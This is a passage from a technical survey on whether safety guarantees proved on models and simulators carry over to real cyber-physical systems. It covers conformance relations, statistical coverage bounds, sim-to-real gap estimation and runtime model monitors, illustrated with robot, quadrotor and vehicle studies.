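In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh apply such a distance to whole trajectories. They train a network to predict simulated trajectories, compute its reachable sets and enlarge them by a calibrated error bound, much as CDDR does. If the total variation distance between simulated and real trajectories is at most τ, the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the simulator and the real system. So to guarantee 80% coverage on the real system with τ = 0.15, they calibrate for slightly over 95% in the simulator.

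They tested this by changing the parameters of simulated systems. The last two columns give the share of trajectories whose errors stayed within the calibrated bound.

| System | State variables | Promised | Shift allowed | Actual shift | With allowance | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.145 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.240 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
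| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 77% | 0.225 | 0.209 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Training took almost two hours, and computing the quadrotor's sets for 100 steps then took two and a half minutes. The final sets contained all test trajectories even without the allowance, because other approximations had made them wider than necessary.

The method scales to twelve variables, but the coverage it guarantees must be below 1 − τ. A 99% guarantee is possible only if the shift τ is smaller than 0.01. In the example with the wrong deviation, the probabilities of a safe run differ by 0.76 − 0.29 = 0.47, so τ is at least 0.47 and the method could guarantee no more than 53%.

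Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that τ is usually unknown beforehand and suggest estimating it from data. They used 300,000 trajectories for this in their tests, which was possible because the "real" system was also a simulation. An engineer with even a few hundred suitable hardware runs would often do better to calibrate the error bound directly on those runs, which makes τ unnecessary. An allowance for shift is most useful when there are hardly any real runs, but τ is then largely a guess because there is so little data to estimate it from.

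## When does a property proved on a model carry over to the real system?

A proof about a model applies to the real system if the model allows everything that system can do. Conformance relations define which behaviors the model must allow. Each compares the system and the model from the same starting state under the same commands.

| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over to the real system |
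|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each output at its own step | "The output never enters the unsafe set" |
| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs | Also properties that link outputs at different steps |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states and outputs together | Also properties of the internal state |

Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference between single outputs and sequences with a pendulum that hangs at rest. The only disturbance is a single nudge, which shifts the angle to a or −a. In their discrete-time model, the angle stays there for one more step, so the second reading, y₂, always equals the first, y₁. Each reading can be a or −a, so the sets for the two steps admit the sequence (a, −a), which this pendulum cannot produce.

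Suppose a real system produces the readings (a, −a), and an engineer uses the pendulum as its model. The model is reachset-conformant because each reading lies in the model's reachable set for that step. If the engineer proves that the angle never exceeds a, the result also holds for the real system. A proof that the two readings are equal does not carry over, although it is correct for the model.

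Whether a system avoids an unsafe set can be checked separately at each time step. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, therefore call reachset conformance both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety. They add that if an engineer checks conformance against over-approximated sets, the tool that later verifies safety must compute sets that are at least as loose. In the running example, bounding the state and the command separately gave ±1.5 after one step, while the exact set is ±0.5. A real vehicle at 0.7 would pass a conformance check against the loose set, but a safety proof that used the exact set would not cover it.

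The theorem in the first section assumes simulation conformance, the strictest of the three. At every step, some w in W must take the model from the plant's real state to its next real state. An engineer can check this only by measuring the full state.

### Tolerances in time and value

Many engineering models are deterministic and predict a single trajectory, which will never match a real one exactly. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues therefore measure conformance as a distance in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014). Roughly, two outputs are (τ, ε)-close if every point of either one has a counterpart in the other within τ in time and ε in value. The time tolerance matters when outputs change suddenly. If a valve opens at 1.00 seconds in the model and at 1.05 seconds in reality, the outputs differ by the valve's full range for 0.05 seconds, but a time tolerance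 of 0.05 seconds is enough to match them.

A safety proof carries over if it leaves enough margin. If the modelled vehicle stays within 1.7 of the lane's centre and the real vehicle stays within ε = 0.2 of the modelled one, the real vehicle stays within 1.9 of the centre.

To test conformance, Abbas and colleagues search for a starting state and an input that drive the two outputs further apart than the tolerance allows. The search can miss violations, so finding none does not prove conformance. They also explain that testing the finished system against its specification is not enough, because parts of the specification may exist only in plain language and nobody specifies everything a complex system does.

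Other versions of conformance change what has to match between the model and the real system. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016) also lets discrete events happen slightly early or late. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) requires agreement only on chosen temporal-logic formulas and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

### Finding the smallest uncertainty sets

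As the earlier example with 999 perfect predictions and one large miss showed, a model with a small average error can be useless for safety. Conformance synthesis keeps such a model as the nominal model and adds just enough uncertainty to cover the recorded runs. ConfID, the method by Lützow and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Decide where uncertainty can enter: the starting state, the commands, the dynamics or the sensor readings. Fix the directions in which each can vary, but leave the sizes open.
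2. For each recorded run, simulate the nominal model and subtract its predictions from the measurements.
3. Find the sizes that give the smallest reachable sets while still explaining all these differences. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
4. If the model is nonlinear, add further uncertainty to make up for the linear approximation in the third step.

The choice of relation mainly affects the third step. Reachset conformance allows a different sequence of uncertainties to reproduce each measurement, while trace conformance requires one sequence that reproduces the whole run. Simulation conformance restarts the model from the measured state at every step and requires it to reproduce the next state and the output together.

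In the two measurements from the section on data, the state goes from 1 to 0.55 and from 2 to 0.95. If the nominal model multiplies the state by 0.5, the differences between the measured and predicted states are +0.05 and −0.05, so the smallest disturbance set is ±0.05. If it multiplies the state by 0.6, the differences are −0.05 and −0.25, and the set grows to ±0.25. A poor nominal model leads to a larger set, but the set still covers the data.

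Unlike set-membership identification, this method does not need a disturbance bound beforehand. But sets that only just cover the recorded runs may not cover the next one, so the method needs a bound on how often a new run falls outside them.

### How many new runs do the sets cover?

If the recorded runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution, ConfID's sets cover the new run with an average probability of at least

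1 − d/(n + 1),

where n is the number of recorded runs and d is the number of sizes the method had to find. The distribution can have any shape, and the nominal model can be wrong. A second bound gives the confidence that the coverage is at least 1 − α for the particular recording an engineer has:

confidence ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i)·αⁱ·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n runs. For d = 1, this is the first section's formula for a test with no failures, so 59 runs give 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Each additional size adds as many runs as allowing one more failure in that test would, so two sizes require 93 runs and five require 181.

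Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, a simulated planar quadrotor with 5% more mass and inertia than its model, and recorded data from a KUKA industrial robot. They identified each model from 200 runs, checked it on 100 new ones, and repeated this 50 times. The table shows how many new output sequences the models could reproduce in full. The last column gives the width of the sets per output variable, relative to the reachset-conformant model.

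| Relation required during identification | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Quadrotor, relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trace | 98% | 97% | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 1.67 |

There was little reason to use reachset conformance instead of trace conformance in these tests. The reachable sets of the reachset-conformant pendulum models contained 99% of new runs at every step, but the models could not reproduce any run as a sequence. For the quadrotor, trace conformance made the sets only 1% wider and was faster to compute, taking about 5 seconds instead of 98 for runs of 20 steps.

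The team compared ConfID with two simpler methods. Split conformal calibration finds the sizes from part of the data and uses the rest to rescale them all by one factor. The residual box method encloses the prediction errors in a box and rescales it the same way. All three methods had similar average coverage, but ConfID's varied less. In the quadrotor test, ConfID covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions, while conformal calibration fell short of 90% in up to 12 and the residual box in up to 16. The residual box's sets were also about 30% wider than ConfID's for trace conformance.

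Without a correction for the linear approximation, simulation conformance's coverage of the quadrotor fell from about 90% to 70% as the team increased the disturbances sixteenfold. The correction kept coverage near 96% but made the sets up to 30% wider.

For the KUKA robot, giving every state and input its own size would have required at least 24 sizes, and the average guarantee with 200 runs would have been only 88%. The team used 7 sizes for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance. The reachset-conformant models covered about 98% of new runs, each about half a second long. But all the runs, old and new, were excerpts from the same 34 trajectories, so the test does not show how well the models would cover a movement the robot had never made. The team also smoothed the signals first, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed versions.

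### Connecting conformant models

Different teams model the parts of a large system separately. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that reachset-conformant models of the parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole. The parts can be in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, as long as each input in the loop depends only on earlier outputs. The proof is by induction over time steps. If the model's sets contain every real input so far, they also contain every real output so far, and those outputs determine the next inputs.

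The coverage bound 1 − d/(n + 1) also carries over if d counts the sizes in all the parts, because the probability that at least one part leaves its sets is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. The tests of each part must resemble the conditions that part will operate under in the finished system.

A property proved on a reachset-conformant model may not carry over to the real system when a controller uses feedback. Suppose the second reading in the pendulum example also depends on a command u. The model predicts y₂ = y₁ + u, but the real system follows y₂ = −y₁ + u. For any fixed u, both can produce u + a or u − a, so the model is reachset-conformant. If a controller reads y₁ and commands u = −y₁, the model's angle always goes to exactly 0, but the real system's goes to −2y₁, twice as far from 0 as the first reading.

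The theorem avoids this error because its proof lets the outputs at different steps take any combination of values from their sets. The command can then be a or −a regardless of y₁, and the set for y₂ becomes {−2a, 0, 2a}, which contains the real result. But allowing every combination ignores the fact that the controller opposes the deviation it measures. In the running example with a = 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, a vehicle that starts at the centre stays within ±0.2, but the sets computed this way grow to ±0.1, ±0.25, ±0.475 and so on, and pass the lane edge at the sixth step.

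Trace conformance solves the problem if it holds for every sequence of commands. Whatever the real plant does, some disturbance then makes the model produce the same readings. The controller responds to them with the same commands, so the modelled loop can reproduce the whole run. A tool can then safely track how each command depends on the state. Testing the loop with the controller running also avoids the problem.

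When a model matches the plant only to within a tolerance, feedback can amplify the difference between them. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) shows that feedback preserves (τ, ε) conformance under a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the parts amplify each other's deviations. If each step adds a deviation of at most ε and the loop halves the existing deviation, the total never exceeds 2ε. If the loop instead multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1 at each step, the total can grow without limit, so no fixed tolerance is large enough.

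Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested their approach on a car brake. They modelled the hydraulic unit with a small neural network and the friction with a simple equation, found the uncertainty sets for each separately, and connected the two models. The combined model's sets contained all eight recorded braking runs, on dry, wet and corroded surfaces, but were wider than those of a single physics-based model of the whole brake.

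The statistical guarantee is empty here because the two parts have 21 sizes between them, and 1 − 21/9 is negative. The single model covered two runs the team held back, but its six sizes were found from six runs, so its guaranteed average coverage is only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The team acknowledges that useful guarantees would take many more runs. Those runs would also need different inputs, since all eight existing runs used the same pressure command.

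### Who chooses the test runs?

Measurements can refute conformance, just as they can refute an assumed noise bound, but Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that measurements can never prove it for all behaviours. The coverage bounds hold only for runs chosen in the same way as the tests. If an engineer designs the tests to push the system hard, the bounds don't apply to ordinary operation.

A model identified from a few well-chosen tests can also cover the real system's behavior under conditions between those tests. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, had a three-joint robot arm press down onto a wooden board. Their model switches between two sets of equations, one for free movement and one for contact, with extra uncertainty at the moment of switching. They identified it from ten runs, five at a vertical speed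 of 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model's reachable sets contained all 15 runs at three speeds in between.

At 0.25 m/s the model failed because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, which had not happened noticeably at lower speeds. Adding a single run at 0.25 m/s gave a model that covered all the runs at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s, but its allowance for errors in the contact force rose from about ±154 N to ±240 N. The safety limit in the paper's example was 300 N, so the larger allowance leaves little margin for a proof.

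Tang and Althoff also added one run from a larger robot to the original ten. The new model covered almost all the runs of both robots. The larger robot left the sets only at the lowest speed, by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 seconds.

Changing the controller can have a much worse effect than changing the robot. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, recorded 33 minutes of movement from a six-joint Schunk arm. They obtained 497,880 test cases for each joint by starting a new one at every sample. This number overstates the evidence, because the test cases overlap and all come from the same hand-tuned controller.

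The simplest of the six plant models described only the motion of the joint, while the most detailed also included the velocity estimator and a delay of one 4 ms sample in each direction. All six could conform to the recordings, because the method enlarges each model's uncertainty sets until the model conforms. For each model, the software then searched for the controller gains that would keep the arm closest to its planned path.

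The models that omitted the delay led to gains so high that the real robot became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain 25 times that of the original controller, which was used for the recordings. The most detailed model led to a slightly lower gain than the original, and a validation run with the new controller stayed inside the model's sets for all six joints.

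Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to two causes: reachset conformance does not transfer stability, and the original recordings did not capture the dynamics that the new gains excited. Their remedy is to run the robot with each new controller, add the data if they fall outside the reachable sets, and repeat the design until the new data stay inside. The tests then include the controller's own behaviour, but someone has to run each new controller before knowing whether it is stable. The team warns that unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

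The brake study shows the same effect on a smaller scale. When the team doubled the pressure controller's gain, the pressure rose faster and left the old model's sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They enlarged the sets to include the new run, but one run is little evidence of how the next will behave. When no measurements are available after a change, they suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which carries no statistical guarantee.

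An engineer who redesigns the controller repeatedly cannot simply apply the coverage bound to all the runs collected during the redesigns, because each batch depends on the earlier ones. Once the model and controller are final, the engineer can apply the 59-run test to new runs, counting any run that leaves the sets as a failure. The test works regardless of how the engineer arrived at the model.

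If all 59 runs are also safe, they give an upper bound on the controller's failure rate without any model. A conformant model is therefore most useful when the same recordings can be used for several controllers. The test commands then have to include the commands each controller would issue, and the coverage guarantee still applies to the mix of commands tested, not to any one controller.

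## How well does success in simulation predict success on hardware?

A simulator can run a controller thousands of times overnight, but those runs are evidence about hardware only if the simulator predicts what the hardware does. An engineer can measure how well it does so by running the controller in simulation and on hardware under the same conditions. The engineer can then use these paired runs to set a disturbance bound for the simulator or to correct its success rate.

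### The largest discrepancy

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, turn paired runs into a disturbance bound:

1. Draw a starting state and a command at random.
2. Apply the command to the robot for one step and record where the robot ends up.
3. Compute where the model would end up from the same state, and record the distance between the two.
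4. After N pairs, take the largest distance, Λ.
5. Add a random disturbance of size at most Λ to every step of the simulator, and test the controller there.

As in the test with no failures, the probability that a new pair exceeds Λ is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The method was tested on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. The model for both is a unicycle that moves in the direction it faces and turns at the commanded rate. The robots had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, which on the Robotarium included three moving robots.

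| | Robotarium | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Pairs used | 600 | 100 |
| New pairs within the gap (95% confidence) | At least 99.5% | At least 97% |
| Success in the disturbed simulator (95% confidence) | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

On the Robotarium, the sim-to-real gap estimated from the first 600 pairs was 0.198, which was larger than 99.5% of the discrepancies across all 2,400 pairs. The hardware runs are too few to confirm a 99% success rate, since even 40 runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above 7%.

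The certified 99% applies to the disturbed simulator, not to the robots. The guarantee on the gap covers a single step, but a run can last 200 steps. If the errors at different steps were independent, the guarantee could hold even if all 200 errors stayed within the gap in only 37% of runs on the Robotarium and 0.2% on the quadruped. Scoring whole runs, as CDDR does, would avoid this problem.

Drawing the disturbances at random also makes the simulated conditions too easy. A misaligned wheel, for example, pushes a real robot steadily to one side. In the running example with a = 1, a steady push of 0.1 takes the vehicle from the centre past 0.18 at the fourth step, but disturbances drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 take it past 0.18 on that side in fewer than one step in 3,000.

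Trying several controllers weakens the simulated test as well. If ten bad controllers each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes about 40% of the time. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows, using a simulated robot hand, that the test must be corrected for this. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten versions of each controller but then checked the final ones in 20,000 simulated scenarios, which supported the 99% figure.

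### A gap that depends on state and command

The gap of 0.198 is a single number that has to cover the worst case for every state and command. It probably comes mostly from the heading, because in 0.033 seconds a Robotarium robot can drive at most 0.7 cm and turn at most 0.10 radians. A robot that was still following its previous command could be off by up to 0.21 radians. But because the same number also applies to position, the simulated robot can jump 0.198 m sideways, 30 times as far as it can drive in one step.

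Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace the number with a function γ(x, u) that bounds the error of each state variable separately, depending on the state and the command. They measure the discrepancy on a grid of states and commands, train a network whose output lies above all the measurements, and add a margin to cover the points between grid points. The margin relies on Lipschitz constants, as do the error bounds for neural plant models. An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model plus a disturbance of up to γ(x, u).

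Sangeerth and Jagtap tested their method in a high-fidelity simulator, Gazebo, instead of on a real robot. A controller designed without the gap function drove the simulated wheeled robot into an obstacle, while one designed with it reached the target. The bound was loose. The published constants add a margin of about 0.20 m to a learned gap of at most 0.11 m, when the robot can move only 0.3 m per step in each direction. Collecting the data and training took a day and a half, and placing a real robot at every grid point would be harder. Hardware tests are left to future work, so the guarantee relates a simple model to a detailed simulator and does not yet cover a real robot.

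*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) found that randomness within the Gazebo simulator affected safety. A controller based on an earlier gap function, which assumed a simulator without randomness, collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same start. A controller based on the paper's new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. However, the new theorem bounds only the average next state, so it covers the average trajectory and not individual runs. The average trajectory could pass safely through the middle of a doorway even if half the runs hit the left post and half hit the right.

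### When simulated runs save hardware runs

Some engineers want to know a robot's average success rate, not its worst error. Prediction-powered inference estimates it from many simulated runs and corrects the result with a few pairs:

estimate = average of the simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

The correction removes the simulator's bias, so the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator greatly overestimates success. The estimate's precision depends on how much the difference varies from pair to pair.

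Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of runs, both in simulation and on hardware. Its hardware success rate can be estimated from hardware runs alone, or by pairing each hardware run with a simulated one and using the average difference in outcome to correct the success rate from unlimited simulated runs. The variance of one hardware outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the variance of the difference within a pair equals the share of pairs whose outcomes disagree. If 10% disagree, 0.10/0.16 × 100, or about 63 pairs, give as precise an estimate as 100 hardware runs alone. If the simulator's failures are unrelated to the real ones, 32% disagree and it takes 200 pairs, so using the simulator this way makes the estimate worse even though its success rate is exactly right.

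*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by weighting the simulated results according to their correlation ρ with the real ones. With n pairs and k further simulated runs, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²·k/(k + n).

| Pairs that disagree | Correlation | Pairs that replace 100 hardware runs, plain correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.88 | 25 | 24 |
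| 10% | 0.69 | 63 | 53 |
| 16% | 0.50 | 100 | 75 |
| 32% | 0 | 200 | 100 |

In experiments too, simulation saved more hardware trials when its results correlated more strongly with those on hardware. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, using 60 paired simulation and hardware trials at a time. Simulation saved more than 25% of the hardware trials for one controller, with a correlation of 0.72, and more than 20% for another, with a correlation of 0.59. When they tested the second controller from only the three easiest of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no hardware trials.

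For self-driving cars, Luo, Yang and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and the correlation between simulated and real results reached 0.995. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulations, they could estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as with 807 real drives. For a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07. A learned correction raised it to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 6%.

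An engineer rarely knows the correlation beforehand, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart. Badithela and colleagues also warn that Sim2Val's confidence intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs, because the intervals rely on an estimated variance.

Pairing can be impractical because it requires recreating every real run in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network on unpaired simulations and older recordings to predict real outcomes, then corrects the network's predictions with new real runs. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, but the new runs still have to come from deployment conditions.

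### Simulation cannot shorten a clean record

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the failure rate on hardware without needing paired data. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that rate before every hardware run, using the simulators to choose the stake. Bets against the true rate are fair, so the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method excludes every rate against which the wealth has reached 20, and the remaining rates form the interval. The interval is valid however bad the simulators are, but bad simulators lead to bad bets, which make it wider. In tests with up to 30 real outcomes, the intervals were on average 32% narrower than those from other methods.

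The betting rules also limit how much a simulator can help when no run fails. The largest allowed bet against a failure rate of 5% multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 after each clean run. The wealth is 19.6 after 58 clean runs and 20.6 after 59, so even with a perfect simulator the gambler needs 59 clean hardware runs, the same number as the test without a simulator.

Pairs of simulated and hardware runs do no better. If 100 pairs all agree, they exclude only disagreement rates above about 3%. Even if a million simulated runs then produce no failures, the real failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, the same limit that the 100 failure-free hardware runs give on their own. Simulation reduces the number of hardware trials needed when outcomes vary and the simulator predicts that variation, but a robot that almost never fails has little variation to predict. Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge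 that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical concerns.

To get a low failure bound from simulation, an engineer has to assume a limit on the shift between the simulator and the robot, as Hashemi and colleagues do. Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much their bounds weaken for a given shift.

### Training on many simulators

Many learned controllers are trained with domain randomization, which draws new values for friction, mass, sensor noise and other parameters at the start of each training run. This prevents the controller from depending on the quirks of a single simulator.

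*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much less reward such a controller earns on the real system than the best controller for that system. The bound assumes that one of the candidate simulators matches the real system exactly, and that training finds the controller with the best average result. If there are finitely many simulators and they differ clearly, the total loss over H steps grows no faster than (log H)³, so the loss per step approaches zero in long runs. The controller needs memory to achieve this, because it has to identify the simulator from its first steps.

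The proof also assumes that the controller can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. This excludes irreversible failures such as car crashes, which matter most for safety. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which makes the bound useless.

Training a controller for the best average result across simulators also allows it to fail badly in one of them. A controller that always succeeds in 99 simulators and always crashes in the hundredth has an average success rate of 99%. If the hundredth simulator matches the real robot, the controller will crash every time on hardware.

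Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version of domain randomization that fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recorded hardware data. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the data grow, but only if some choice of parameters reproduces the real system and the data can distinguish it from other choices. If the real gears had play that the simulator didn't model, the first condition would fail, whatever values of mass and friction the training included. Domain randomization can make a controller more tolerant of errors in the simulator, but a bound on the controller's real failure rate requires evidence from the real system.

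### What 59 good runs can miss

A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 55% chance of never appearing in 59 runs. If it doesn't appear, the paired-run method's estimate of the gap excludes it, however large the discrepancy would have been. The simulator won't produce the fault either unless someone has modeled it.

A comparison between simulation and hardware can miss a fault that occurs during testing if it measures the wrong quantity. Akella and colleagues compared how the robots moved under randomly chosen commands. For the F1/10 car, such a comparison could have shown an excellent match, because the lost LiDAR rays changed the controller's sensor data but not the car's response to steering. A companion study, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), measures the gap in the outcome of the task, such as the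 smallest distance to an obstacle, so it includes the effect of any fault that changes the outcome in the tests. Subtracting the largest gap from the worst simulated outcome gives a lower bound for the hardware, though only for the average outcome under each test condition. The search for the largest gap uses a Gaussian process, so the guarantee also requires a bound on the norm of an unknown function.

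The gap also differed between the environments in which the robot walked, so a gap measured on one floor may underestimate the gap on another, just as it may for a new controller.

Laboratory trials can easily fail to be independent. On the Robotarium, the team held each random command for 50 steps to make successive pairs nearly independent, but *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can still be correlated through a shared setup or operator. For example, if one hallway in five had a reflective wall that made a car crash every time, 59 runs in a single randomly chosen hallway would have an 80% chance of all succeeding. If a new hallway were drawn at random for each run, that chance would fall to about two in a million.

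## Can a deployed system detect that its model no longer holds?

The tests described so far all run before deployment, and a worn tyre or a new floor can invalidate their results afterwards. A runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, can keep checking the proof's assumption that disturbances stay within W. At each tick, it predicts the next state with the nominal model, then subtracts the prediction from the next measurement to get the residual. If no disturbance in W could have produced that residual, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system usually switches to a fallback controller, such as one that brakes. If no alarm has been raised, this shows only that the measurements so far are consistent with the model.

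### What sensor noise hides

In the running example with a = 1, |w| ≤ 0.1 and a perfect sensor, the residual equals w, so any disturbance above 0.1 triggers an alarm at the next tick. Now suppose each reading y = x + v can be wrong by up to 0.1. The monitor knows the command, so the residual is

y(k+1) − y(k) − u(k) = w(k) + v(k+1) − v(k).

The two sensor errors can add up to 0.2 to the residual, so it can reach 0.3 without any violation. They can also cancel up to 0.2 of a real disturbance, so with the threshold at 0.3, an alarm is certain only when the disturbance exceeds 0.5, five times the bound. If the sensor errors are independent and uniformly distributed, lowering the threshold to 0.1 would cause false alarms in a quarter of all steps even with no disturbance.

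A monitor can do better by summing the residuals. The sensor errors cancel except those in the first and last readings, so the sum over n steps can reach 0.1n + 0.2 without a violation. We calculated how both checks respond to a steady disturbance, assuming uniform sensor errors for the single-step check.

| Steady disturbance | Chance of an alarm per step, single-step check | Latest alarm, using the whole history |
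|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.1% | Step 41 |
| 0.15 | 3% | Step 9 |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | Step 5 |
| 0.3 | 50% | Step 3 |
| 0.6 | 100% | Step 1 |

Noise therefore delays the detection of a persistent violation, and a single gust of 0.4 can go undetected by both checks. An engineer can allow for this by proving safety for a larger disturbance than the one the monitor's threshold is set for. A proof for |w| ≤ 0.5 keeps the vehicle within ±1.1, still well inside its lane, and the threshold of 0.3 then detects every disturbance above 0.5 at the next tick. However, some alarms will come from disturbances the proof already covers.

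### Deriving the check from the proof

If a plant has nonlinear equations and several operating modes, an engineer who writes the check by hand can easily omit a condition that the proof needs. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives the check from the verified model. The model is a program in differential dynamic logic, a formal language that combines control decisions with differential equations. The check tests whether some run of the model leads from one set of measurements to the next. Before deployment, a theorem prover converts this test into an arithmetic formula and proves each step of the conversion. During operation, the system only has to evaluate the formula with the measured numbers.

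ModelPlex produces a controller monitor, which checks whether the chosen action was allowed, and a model monitor, which checks whether the plant responded as modelled. The water tank from the first section holds 10 litres, and its controller runs every second. At a level of 9.5 litres, the controller monitor rejects an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, and a fallback can replace the command before the valve moves. At 9 litres, an inflow of 0.5 litres per second is allowed. If the valve delivers 10% too much, the level rises to 9.55 litres instead of 9.5, and the model monitor raises an alarm while the tank still has room. If the level had started at 9.5 litres, the same error would have overfilled the tank before the alarm.

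Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a suitable fallback preserves safety if it replaces a forbidden command before the command takes effect. Their theorem about model violations is weaker, because it covers a fallback that starts before the step in which the plant deviates from the model, but the monitor detects the deviation only after that step. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model again once the fallback takes over.

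The same paper extends ModelPlex to noisy sensors. The monitor accepts two successive readings if the model allows a transition between some pair of true states, each within the sensor error of its reading. This gives the threshold of 0.3 in the running example. In an aircraft example, another plane flies at a constant speed of 0.5, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.1. A monitor that compares only successive readings allows them to differ by up to 0.2. It therefore misses a gradual drift at two successive steps and raises an alarm only when a single jump exceeds 0.2. A monitor that tracks all speeds compatible with earlier readings detects the drift sooner.

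In simulations with perfect sensors, these monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor noise, the water-tank monitor raised false alarms in about 7% of the steps that followed the model, and about 6% of the steps it accepted were violations. The train-controller monitor had a false-alarm rate of about 2% and missed no violations.

### A model that rarely matched

In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to build a shield that picks the neural network's highest-rated action among those that satisfy the controller monitor. Such a shield normally acts only while the model monitor confirms that traffic behaves as modelled, because otherwise the proof does not show which actions are safe. But the simulator differed so much from the model that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. The team therefore checked only whether the current state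 was in the safe region, where, according to the model, braking is enough to avoid a collision. Even this check needed looser speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

The shield still prevented every crash in that simulator, but the relaxed check no longer tests whether the proof applies. In the earlier example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the model requires a gap of 10 m. Suppose the gap is 15 m, which is in the safe region, but the following car's brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed minimum of 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², the following car hits it even if it brakes immediately. The relaxed check would detect a problem about 1.1 seconds into the emergency, when the following car is already braking as hard as it can. A full model monitor could have detected the weak brakes the first time the car used them, perhaps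 days earlier.

### Searching for an explanation

ModelPlex needs equations that a theorem prover can handle. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) uses random sampling instead, so it also works when the plant model is a neural network. It tries random values for the unknown quantities, such as the car's position and heading, until the model reproduces the measurements to within a tolerance. If it finds such values, the measurements are certainly consistent with the model.

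Showing that no such values exist is harder. When a sampled value fails, ModelGuard uses the model's Lipschitz constant to rule out nearby values too. If the prediction misses by 0.5, the tolerance is 0.2 and the constant is 3, no value within (0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 0.1 of that sample can explain the measurements. The tool reports the share of possible values it has ruled out as its confidence that the measurements are inconsistent with the model.

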